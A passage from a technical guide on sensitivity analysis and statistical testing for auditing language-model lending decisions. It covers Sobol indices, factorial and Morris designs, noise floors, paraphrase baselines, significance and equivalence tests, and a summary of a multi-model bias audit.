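| Income | Source | Framing | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Agency | Positive | 0.95 |
| High | Agency | Negative | 0.75 |
| High | Landlord | Positive | 0.65 |
| High | Landlord | Negative | 0.85 |
| Low | Agency | Positive | 0.35 |
| Low | Agency | Negative | 0.15 |
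| Low | Landlord | Positive | 0.05 |
| Low | Landlord | Negative | 0.25 |

In the baseline case, the high earner with a landlord's reference and the negative framing has an 85% chance of approval. Switching to an agency's reference lowers the chance to 75%, and switching to the positive framing instead lowers it to 65%. Changing both raises it to 95%, although adding the two separate effects would predict 55%. A tester who had started from an agency's reference would have reported that the positive framing raises approval by 20 points rather than lowering it by 20.

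*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses a cube to show how little of the input space is covered by changing one factor at a time. If three factors can each vary over a range, the possible inputs fill a cube. Moving one factor at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All of these points lie within the sphere that just fits inside the cube, which takes up about half of its volume. In ten dimensions the equivalent sphere takes up 0.25% of the space, and the design leaves the rest unexplored.

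With ten two-valued factors, changing one factor at a time from a baseline covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 1%. That percentage slightly exaggerates the problem, since any affordable set of prompts leaves most combinations untested. The more serious defect is that the design never changes two factors together, so repeating the runs cannot reveal an interaction.

Changing one factor at a time is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017, and concluded that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They found that 34% of the papers changed one factor at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Testing one factor at a time is adequate when the model is linear, but only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model.

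*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) also applied the design to language models. In a simulated technology forum, it varied the agents' personas and the temperature separately around one baseline. Neutral personas cut average toxicity by 46.7%, while temperature had a comparatively weak effect. The paper presents this as a local check around the baseline. The results can't support a broader conclusion, because temperature might matter more once the personas are neutral.

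The lender's basic test changes one thing in each of 500 past files. This gives it 500 different starting points, and Saltelli and colleagues count such repeated designs as global. If half of the files contain an agency's reference and half a landlord's, comparing the two halves will show the framing effect. But the setup is the same in all 500 files, so the test can't show whether the order of the options matters more under one set of instructions than under another. The lender has to vary both to learn that.

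### First-order and total-order indices

Global sensitivity analysis summarises a model's behaviour as shares of variance. The best-known measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. In the formulas below, y is the output (here the approval probability), V is the variance and E is the average. The first-order index of factor i is

Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

To compute a factor's influence, the tester holds it at each of its values in turn, averages the output over everything else, and measures how much those averages vary. If the factors are independent, the result is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester could fix that factor.

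The total-order index adds all of the factor's interactions:

Tᵢ = E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y)

Here x₋ᵢ means every factor except i, and T stands for "total", not temperature. The tester now holds the other factors fixed, measures how much the output varies as factor i changes, and averages that over all settings of the others. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2022) explains that a total-order index near zero means the factor contributes almost nothing. A first-order index near zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

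In the loan example, the average probability is 0.5, and the variance across the eight cells is 0.1025. High earners average 0.80 and low earners 0.20. The variance of those two averages is 0.09, so the first-order index of income is 0.09 / 0.1025 = 0.878. The two sources average 0.55 and 0.45, with a variance of 0.0025, so the first-order index of source is 0.0025 / 0.1025 = 0.024. Both framings average 0.50, so the first-order index of framing is zero.

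To compute the total-order index of framing, the tester compares cells that differ only in framing. Each pair is 0.20 apart and has a variance of 0.01, so dividing by the total variance gives an index of 0.01 / 0.1025 = 0.098. Cells that differ only in source are 0.30 apart under the positive framing and 0.10 apart under the negative one. Their variances, 0.0225 and 0.0025, average 0.0125, so the index of source is 0.0125 / 0.1025 = 0.122.

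| Factor | Average effect, in points | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Source | 10 | 0.024 | 0.122 |
| Framing | 0 | 0 | 0.098 |

Income has the same value in both columns because it interacts with nothing. For source and framing, the columns differ by 0.098, which is their shared interaction. Framing raises approval by 20 points when the reference comes from an agency and lowers it by 20 points when the reference comes from a landlord. These effects average to zero, so a profile that listed only average effects would show framing as having no influence.

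Since the interaction counts towards both factors, the total-order indices add up to more than 1. A lender that wants shares adding up to 1 can split each interaction equally among the factors involved, which gives income 0.878, source 0.073 and framing 0.049. These are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem that connects them to Sobol indices. The equal split doesn't show that framing acts only through its interaction with the source.

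Shares of variance can also make a serious effect look trivial, because variance squares the effects. The source of the reference moves approval by 10 points on average, enough to concern a compliance lawyer, but its first-order index is only 0.024. The shares also depend on how far the other factors vary. If the lender had tested two incomes so close together that income moved approval by 10 points instead of 60, the total-order index of framing would have risen from 0.098 to 0.667, even though its effect in points would have been the same. The indices are good for ranking factors and finding interactions, but the expected ranges and tolerances in a profile should stay in percentage points.

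The mix of cases also affects the results, even when the model stays the same. If agencies wrote 90% of the references instead of half, positive framing would raise approval by 16 points on average instead of zero. The total-order index of source would fall from 0.122 to 0.045 while that of framing stayed at about 0.099, so the two would swap places in the ranking. A lender should therefore take the mix from its own applications, record it with the profile and recompute the indices when its customers change.

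### Factorial designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of values, as in the table of eight cells. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used one on invented freelancer profiles. Crossing all the attributes removes the correlations found in real profiles, which lets researchers isolate each one's effect. The cost of human evaluation usually limits such experiments, but a language model makes them affordable. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) crossed 12 consumer credit files with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, to get 480 lending prompts.

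The design works equally well on the parts of a prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides the prompt into slots with one or more possible texts each, runs all the combinations and estimates each text's influence by regression. Three slots with three texts each give 27 prompts, and each additional slot of that size triples the number.

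The lender needs only four versions of a file to measure one interaction: the original, two with one change each, and one with both changes. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) recommends such quartets for groups that are too small to analyse otherwise. For the high earner in the loan example, positive framing adds 20 points with an agency's reference and subtracts 20 with a landlord's. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 40 points, and would be zero if the effects of framing and reference added up.

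The arithmetic is easier to misread with more than two factors. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) combined three answer formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. It adds each factor's separate effect to the baseline, subtracts that sum from the actual result and calls the remainder the three-way interaction. But the remainder also contains every pairwise interaction, since the sum includes only separate effects. A lender that finds a large remainder should check the pairwise interactions before concluding that all three factors interact.

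*LLM GerryMandering* also points out that whether two effects add up depends on the scale of measurement. In the earlier option-order example, listing "decline" first lowered every applicant's score equally, so order did not interact with the strength of the application on the score scale. The two did interact in approval probability, because borderline applicants lost far more than strong ones. The lender should report such interactions in percentage points of approval probability, because applicants receive decisions, not scores. The framing effect in the loan example reverses direction, so the interaction would remain on any scale that keeps the order of the outcomes.

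Full factorial designs double in size with each additional two-valued factor, so testers often run only a fraction of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used half of the 32 combinations of five on-off factors in training small language models. It coded each factor as +1 or −1 and kept the 16 combinations whose product is +1. This lets testers estimate each single effect and pairwise interaction separately from the others. However, each single effect remains mixed with the interaction of the other four factors, and each pairwise interaction with that of the other three. The estimates are trustworthy only if those three- and four-way interactions are small.

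Halving a design with three factors is much riskier. Keeping only the loan cells where x₁x₂x₃ = +1 leaves four, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05. High earners now average 0.90 and low earners 0.10, so income appears to shift the probability by 80 percentage points instead of 60, and framing appears to have no effect. This happens because the interaction between source and framing can't be separated from the effect of income in these four cells. For ten two-valued factors, a standard fraction of 128 of the 1,024 combinations keeps pairwise interactions separate from single effects and from one another.

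### Conjoint experiments

Factorial designs become unwieldy when factors have many values, such as dozens of employers. Social scientists then often use conjoint or vignette experiments, in which a respondent judges invented cases with attributes drawn at random. These experiments usually estimate the average marginal component effect, which is the same quantity as the average effect in a sensitivity profile. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a case when one attribute changes, with the other attributes averaged over their joint distribution.

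Like any average, this measure can hide opposite effects that cancel out. In the loan example, it would give zero for framing. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes the remedy, a conditional version that holds chosen attributes fixed. Framing would then show +20 points when the reference comes from an agency and −20 when it comes from a landlord. To find this, the lender has to think of making that comparison or include the products of factors in its regression.

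The standard analysis assumes that one answer doesn't affect the next and that a case's position on the page makes no difference. A lender can satisfy the first assumption by starting a fresh session for every prompt, which is impossible with human respondents. The assumption about position often fails for language models, so *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel choices, includes display position in its regression along with ratings, number of reviews and price. It reports effects in percentage points because the raw coefficients of a logit model, a common alternative, are not comparable across models or temperatures.

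### Morris screening

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, is a way to find, with few runs, which of many factors to study more closely. The tester starts from a random combination and changes the factors one at a time, keeping each change. For example, the low earner with a landlord's reference has a probability of 0.25 in the negative framing. Changing the framing gives 0.05, then changing the income gives 0.65, and then changing the source gives 0.95. These four prompts give one effect for each factor: −20 percentage points for framing, +60 for income and +30 for source.

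The tester repeats this from other random starting points, with the factors in a different order, and then computes two numbers for each factor. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, shows how much the factor matters. The spread of the effects shows whether the effect depends on the starting point. Over many repetitions, income would have an average size of 60 points and no spread. Source and framing would each have an average size of 20 points and a spread of 20, which clearly indicates an interaction.

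The result doesn't show which factors interact, and a large spread can also come from a curved response to a single factor or from noise. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes Morris as a frequent first step before a more demanding analysis, and as easy to apply to any black-box model.

### Variance-based sampling and the budget

To estimate both Sobol indices for factors with many values, the tester draws N random cases, called A, and another N, called B. For each factor, the tester then makes a copy of A in which only that factor's values come from B. With k factors this makes k + 2 sets of N prompts. Puy and colleagues compared eight formulas for the total-order index under widely varying conditions, and one by the statistician Michiel Jansen was among the most accurate:

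Tᵢ = Σ(y − y′)² / (2N · V(y))

Here y is the output for a case in A, y′ is the output for the same case with factor i replaced, and the sum is over all N cases. The first-order indices require the runs of B.

For ten factors and N = 1,000, the design needs N(k + 2) = 12,000 prompts. Engineers regularly run analyses of about this size. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) used 1,000 × (18 + 2) = 20,000 evaluations to analyse 18 uncertain inputs to a design for a pair of satellites. Morris screening with r = 20 starting points needs r(k + 1) = 220 prompts for ten factors. The table compares the designs for ten two-valued factors, before any repeats.

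| Design | Prompts | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time from one baseline | 11 | Checking that the test software works |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Average effects and pairwise interactions |
| Morris, 20 starting points | 220 | Screening a long list |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Interactions of every order among a few factors |
| Conjoint | Chosen by the tester | Attributes with many values |
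| Variance-based, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | Both indices for factors with many values or a realistic mix |

If all ten factors have only two values, variance-based sampling, the design that needs the most runs, is a poor choice. Only 1,024 different prompts exist, so the lender could run every one and compute the indices directly. Variance-based sampling is worth the extra runs when incomes, loan amounts and phrasings vary as they do in real applications. The lender can also treat the whole applicant file as one factor with 500 values and draw a file at random along with the settings of the setup.

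A lender with 30 candidate factors might begin with Morris screening, which takes 20 × 31 = 620 prompts, and then run a factorial design on the eight or ten factors that moved decisions most. It should also include the legally sensitive factors in the second stage, whatever the screening finds. A 2-point penalty for having a certain name could easily be screened out, but it may matter more to the lender than a 15-point effect of the loan's purpose.

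### What language models change

Sobol and Morris had numerical models in mind, such as simulations of rivers or engines, but many factors in a prompt are categories. No value lies halfway between the names Anna and Amina, so there is no slope to measure. The variance formulas still work because they require only a list of values and the probability of each. But the lender has to choose the list, and an index for "first name" based on ten names may differ considerably from one based on a hundred.

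*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* notes that Sobol indices also require independent factors and a single numerical output. Loan applications violate the first condition because income is related to occupation, age and the amount requested. If the lender draws these fields separately, it will create applicants such as a surgeon who earns $1,400 a month, and the model may respond to the implausible combination rather than to the income. If it keeps the fields together, it can't tell their effects apart. As a compromise, the lender can vary related fields as one block, such as a full employment record, and cross that block with factors that can change freely. Within the block, it can use matched pairs that stay plausible.

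The output must be numerical, which is easy when the model can only approve or decline. If there is a third option, such as referring the file to a person, the lender can code each option as 1 when the model chooses it and 0 otherwise, then compute a separate set of indices for each. Free text needs an extra step to extract a decision or a score. A second language model often does this, and its errors and sensitivities then become part of the measurement.

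Randomness in the model's answers causes the most trouble. In the loan example, half of all individual answers are approvals, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The three factors account for 0.1025 of this, and the remaining 0.1475 is sampling noise. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018) warn in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* that even moderate noise inflates the indices, especially the total-order ones. Here, a factor with no influence would get a total-order index of 0.1475 / 0.25 = 0.59, and framing would get 0.63.

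In Jansen's formula, (y − y′)² equals 1 if a yes-or-no decision flips and 0 if it doesn't, so the index is the flip rate divided by twice the variance. In this example, two runs of an identical prompt disagree 29.5% of the time, which gives the index of 0.295 / 0.5 = 0.59. Runs that differ in framing disagree 33.5% of the time, but half of the random replacements leave the framing unchanged, so the index for framing is 0.63 rather than 0.335 / 0.5 = 0.67.

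Kotlyarov and Prikhodko's remedy is to add a dummy factor that cannot affect the output, such as a number in the lender's test log that never enters the prompt. Its total-order index, T₀, measures the noise, and the corrected index of any other factor is

(Tᵢ − T₀) / (1 − T₀)

For framing, the formula gives (0.63 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.098, the value without noise. The derivation assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the inputs, but yes-or-no answers are noisiest when the probability of a yes is near 50%. The formula still holds for a lender, as long as the runs are independent and the average answer to each prompt equals its approval probability. However, the corrected estimates are less precise, because each requires subtracting one uncertain number from another.

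The lender can also run each prompt several times and analyse the average, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does with a random simulation of infection. Averaging 20 answers per prompt would reduce the false index of a dummy factor from 0.59 to 0.07, but it would also raise the budget from 12,000 queries to 240,000. Morris screening with the same repeats would need 4,400. Without repeats, including the dummy factor adds only 1,000 queries at N = 1,000. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), which tests the prompts of simulated people in an epidemic, warns that such analyses can require a prohibitive amount of computation when one run involves many agents, though a single loan decision requires far less.

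Statisticians have proposed other ways to handle random outputs. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) computes a separate set of indices for each realisation of the noise and studies how they vary. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) mentions an approach that treats the source of randomness as one more input. Both methods are hard to apply through a commercial service, because the customer usually can't fix the random draw. A lender also seldom needs them, since it mainly wants to know how a factor changes an applicant's chance of approval.

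Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the noise, but it would also change the profile. In the example, approval rates are above 50% in every high-income cell and below 50% in every low-income cell. Software that always took the more likely answer would approve every high earner and refuse every low earner, so source and framing would never change a decision. The lender should therefore test at the temperature it will use.

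### Variance decompositions of language models

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, applied this kind of accounting to 15 everyday estimation tasks, such as working out someone's federal tax. They divided the variance in the answers among the purpose of the question, its wording and the model's own randomness. They varied the purpose by changing one key number, for example an income of $30,000, $50,000 or $100,000. They reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English, used GPT-4o-mini to check that the meaning was unchanged, and kept the 50 most diverse versions. They collected 50 answers to each version, so every task required 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 answers per model.

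The share for purpose is a first-order index. The share for wording corresponds to a total-order index, because Kunievsky and Evans measure it separately within each purpose and so include any interaction between wording and purpose. Both are shares of the total variation, including randomness. With randomness included in the total, the shares in the loan example would be 0.36 for income, 0.04 for framing and 0.59 for randomness.

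They tested five open-weight models, three Llama models from Meta and two Gemma models from Google. Some of the results show how much the division varies:

| Task | Model | Purpose | Wording | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on a given income | Llama 70B | 0.933 | 0.003 | 0.065 |
| Federal tax on a given income | Llama 3B | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.627 |
| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 70B | 0.805 | 0.023 | 0.173 |
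| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 8B | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.928 |
| Travel time to Sydney from a given city | Gemma 27B | 0.011 | 0.379 | 0.610 |

Randomness accounted for the largest share of the variance on average for every model. The larger models generally responded more to the purpose and slightly more to the wording. Wording accounted for more than 10% of the variance in only 10 of the 75 combinations of model and task.

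When randomness dominates, wording can have a small share and still move the average answer a long way in absolute terms. Some of the measured shares are also probably too high. With only 50 answers per wording, chance alone would produce an apparent share of about 0.02 unless the analysis corrects for it, and any change of meaning in translation would count as an effect of wording. The share for purpose depends on the three values the researchers picked, since incomes of $30,000 and $100,000 produce very different taxes. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

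Kunievsky and Evans interpret a high share for purpose as evidence that a model has a coherent representation of the world. A lender can use their method without accepting this interpretation, because the method requires only inputs and outputs. For answers without a numerical order, they replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is, and divide it among the same three sources. That version would suit a model that can approve, decline or refer an application.

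Several studies divide variance in similar ways, but their results depend on what else they varied, so a lender can't assume the results apply to its own runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance to a model's own randomness. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the choice among three prompting strategies contributed little compared with other sources. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of a question, changes to the prompt and variation between runs, but its main analysis combines the last two, so the share it reports for prompts is an upper limit.

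According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, wordings and runs shrinks the error from each of them, but no number of runs within one design shrinks the effect of having chosen a particular model, temperature or scoring method. The lender should report the effect of each of these choices as a separate sensitivity.

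Full Sobol or Morris analyses of language models appear to be rare. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density on User-Generated Content Named Entity Recognition* (2026) applied both methods to small models that pick out names in informal text. Both methods identified information density as the most important structural feature, but the output they analysed was the models' performance, not a decision about a person. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applied Sobol's approach to components inside a model. In shopping tasks, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the two models that responded least to ratings had strong order effects, which suggests that one factor can mask another.

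In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) extend sensitivity analysis to a model's internals and test it on four simulated decisions, including credit scoring. Their method indicated that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even where comparing groups' average outcomes suggested little or no bias. They argue that text edits capture abstract concepts such as gender poorly, and that running more prompts doesn't by itself solve the problem.

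## Telling real effects from noise and from the test itself

A language model can change its decision even when the prompt stays the same, so a raw flip rate reflects both chance and the influence of the factor being tested. The test's design can also affect decisions, for instance by always listing one group of applicants first. The lender has to rule out both chance and test design before it concludes that a factor moves decisions.

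### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the lender runs each prompt twice and counts how often the decision changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it for a clinical agent, a program in which a language model makes several decisions in a row about one patient. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs. On their main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so the model may have interpreted a vague question differently from run to run. A lender that finds a high noise floor should therefore check its instructions for vagueness before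 attributing the changes to randomness.

Across six models the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the differences. On the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision had the same result in all ten runs, so all the noise came from the other 21. A lender therefore can't reuse a noise floor measured on another model or another set of files. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), for example, tests flip rates against an assumed 5%, which is twice the noise floor of the least noisy of these six models and about a fifth of the floor of the noisiest.

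Setting the temperature to zero removed the noise from three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and cut it from 23.8% to 2.7% on the fourth. Repeated answers from a model they reached through a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers lowered the main model's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. A lender can use this method in testing only if it also uses it on live applications.

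A model's answers can also drift over time. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, sacrificing one person to save five. It answered yes in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Himmelreich suspects a change in the provider's safety filters or other software around the model. If a lender tested all the applications with the name Anna one week and all those with the name Amina the next, a shift like this would look like an effect of the name. The lender should run both versions in one session, in random order, and log the time and any system identifier that the provider returns.

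### Rewording as a second baseline

Comparing an edited prompt only with an identical rerun can overstate the effect of the edit, because any edit can disturb a model. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the effect of the gender swap could have been mistaken for evidence of bias.

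The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A suitable baseline for a change of first name would replace only a word or two. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) makes swaps of this size, such as replacing "said" with "stated" and "Monday" with "Tuesday". It also replaces "two" with "three", which a lender couldn't treat as neutral if the number referred to missed payments.

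An earlier finding that patients' gender and writing style sway medical models largely disappeared when edits to these details were compared with matched paraphrases. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five involved expressive language on the smaller of two models. In a comparison with identical reruns alone, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model would have seemed to show an effect, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

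A model that changes its diagnosis after a paraphrase is still unreliable, whether or not it is biased. Comparing how many answers change also ignores the direction of the changes. Paraphrases may push some applicants up and others down, while a name could push nearly all of them the same way. Yang and colleagues found such a case when they asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but on the larger model it flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Most of the biographies were so clear that a shift of this size could not change the answer.

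Paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. The medical reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so its many null results are weak evidence that gender has no effect.

### Why a profile needs both flip rates and average effects

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive exactly how noise enters a flip rate. Suppose an applicant's chance of approval is p under the original prompt and q after the change. Two runs of the original prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). One run of each version disagrees with probability

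p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The bracket contains the noise of the two versions, so the flip rate equals their average noise plus the square of the effect. A shift of 10 percentage points adds only 0.1² = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the flip rate. The table applies the formula to a borderline applicant with a 70% chance of approval under the original name.

| Approval chance with the new name | Average noise of the two versions | Expected flip rate |
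|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 60% | 45% | 46% |
| 80% | 37% | 38% |

In the last row, the new name raises the applicant's approval rate by 10 points, but the flip rate falls below the original prompt's 42% noise floor. This happens because decisions become less noisy as the approval rate moves away from 50%. A factor can therefore have an effect even when its flip rate is at or below the noise floor. The lender should measure the average effect as well as the noise under both versions.

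Random flips in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) reran a set of questions about social stereotypes unchanged. GPT-5.2's majority answer changed in 7.2% of the individual comparisons, but its overall choice rates drifted by 1.4 percentage points on average.

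Real effects can cancel in the same way. In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 chose between saving a group of young people and a group of old people, and favoured the young 57% of the time. When the user said they preferred to save the young, the figure rose to 90%. When the user preferred the old, it also rose, to 70%. The model moved 32 points towards the user's preference in the first case and 13 points away from it in the second, which averages to a shift of about 10 points towards the user's preference.

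To check whether a factor pushes decisions in a consistent direction, the lender can use the exact McNemar test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend for audits. The test ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the flips lean one way. If the factor makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the invented loan profile, changing the order of the options produced 38 flips from approval to refusal and 7 in the other direction. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about three times in a million. Suppose changing the name produced 9 flips one way and 6 the other. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 61% of the time. If flips clearly exceed the noise floor but balance out, the lender should look for groups of applicants whom the factor affects in opposite ways.

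### Comparing whole sets of answers

Flips are easy to count when the answer is "approve" or "decline", but not when the model writes a refusal letter. Distribution-based sensitivity analysis was designed for such outputs. It tests whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The idea appeared in a workshop abstract, *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis for large language models*, and Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out a full procedure under a slightly different name:

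1. Collect, say, 20 answers to the original prompt and 20 to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and score how similar the answers are. Twenty original answers form 190 pairs among themselves and 400 pairs with the new answers.
3. Measure how far the two collections of similarity scores differ.
4. Shuffle all 40 answers into two random groups of 20, repeat the calculation, and do this many times. If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999) = 0.01.

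The shuffling moves whole answers rather than similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tried this on a health question by telling models to answer in a certain role. GPT-4's answers did not shift detectably for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, but they did for "comedian". Several small models' answers shifted for medical roles too. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning, as measured by the chosen similarity score.

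The procedure can miss large effects on approve-or-decline decisions. If similarity is 1 for matching decisions and 0 otherwise, step 3 compares the original prompt's noise floor with the flip rate. For an applicant with a 50% chance of approval, both are 50% however the changed prompt affects approval, so the test would probably miss even a change that made approval certain. A lender should compare approval rates directly and use this method only for text.

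A companion paper, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), applies the idea to each word of a prompt. The method replaces the word with its nearest neighbours in meaning and shades the words that shift the answers most. Its distance measure also accounts for how similar the new answers are to one another, which removes the blind spot. A lender could use the shading to find factors for its list. But some words may have much closer neighbours than others, so the scores for two words are not strictly comparable.

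### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the lender knows its noise floor is 5%, and the true flip rate with a factor is 10%. With 50 pairs, it would expect 2.5 flips from noise alone and 5 with the factor, which are hard to tell apart. The table shows results for an exact one-sided test with the risk of a false alarm held to 5% or less. Power is the chance of detecting the effect.

| Pairs | Flips needed to report an effect | Power |
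|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 38% |
| 150 | 13 | 75% |
| 170 | 14 | 81% |

A common target is 80% power, which takes about 170 pairs, though the usual approximation gives 150. Both figures assume the lender already knows its noise floor. If it has to estimate the floor from an equal number of reruns, it needs roughly 340 pairs of each kind.

Running the same files more often is a poor substitute for testing more files. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 4,320 comparisons for their main model, but from only 16 patients, so their 95% interval for the noise floor runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 7.8% to 9.5%. The estimate from an earlier attempt with four patients was 13.6%.

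The detection floor is the smallest effect a test can reliably detect, usually with 80% power. For an average effect, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the invented name test, with 15 flips in 500 pairs, the standard error is 0.77 points and the detection floor is about 2.2 points. The lender should print the detection floor in the profile, because otherwise a reader may take "no significant effect" to mean a 1-point penalty has been ruled out.

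### Many tests, and evidence of no effect

When 36 independent tests of irrelevant factors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value below 0.05 / 36 = 0.0014. Keeping the same power then takes about twice as many samples, according to the formula that Rauba and colleagues give.

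The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, here to 5%. The lender ranks its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / m, the second with 2 × 0.05 / m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then reports every effect up to the last p-value that meets its threshold. With five tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.06 and 0.40, it would report the first three effects, while under Bonferroni it would report only the first.

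Both corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real effects. That suits a researcher who hopes to announce a discovery, but a lender usually hopes to find no effect. The more rows the lender adds, the more likely a real penalty is to miss the threshold. For legally sensitive factors, the lender should therefore have to show that any effect is small.

In an equivalence test, a factor passes only if the whole 90% interval for its average effect lies within the panel's tolerance. With 9 flips against the new name and 6 in its favour among 500 pairs, the average effect is −0.6 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to +0.7. The name narrowly passes at a tolerance of 2 points and fails at 1 point. A loss of 1.9 points, which the 2-point tolerance allows, would mean 190 fewer approvals among 10,000 applicants.

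Narrower tolerances require more pairs. If a name has no effect and 3% of pairs flip by chance, the lender needs about 640 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, and about 2,600 with a tolerance of 1 point. If the interval crosses the limit, the lender hasn't shown whether the factor is harmless or harmful, and needs more files.

### *The Audit Decides the Verdict*

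*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran, September 2026) applies most of these methods in one study. Vohra and Ravikiran started from an earlier finding that models assessing requests for charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

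The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, three from US companies (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with publicly available weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The applicants' names signalled their race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates with ties allowed. Some rankings made the comparison transparent by listing one application under four names. Others disguised it by using applications of different quality. In these, the researchers rotated races through the quality levels and list positions so that no group had an advantage.

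The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. These covered three domains, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and female against male). The results closest to significance favoured Black applicants. In lending, their ratings were 0.045 points higher than White applicants' (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). The uncorrected p-value is about 0.003, but the correction requires 0.0014 or less for the smallest of 36 p-values. A small advantage in ratings therefore remains plausible.

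How much the null results rule out depends on the detection floors:

| Domain | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
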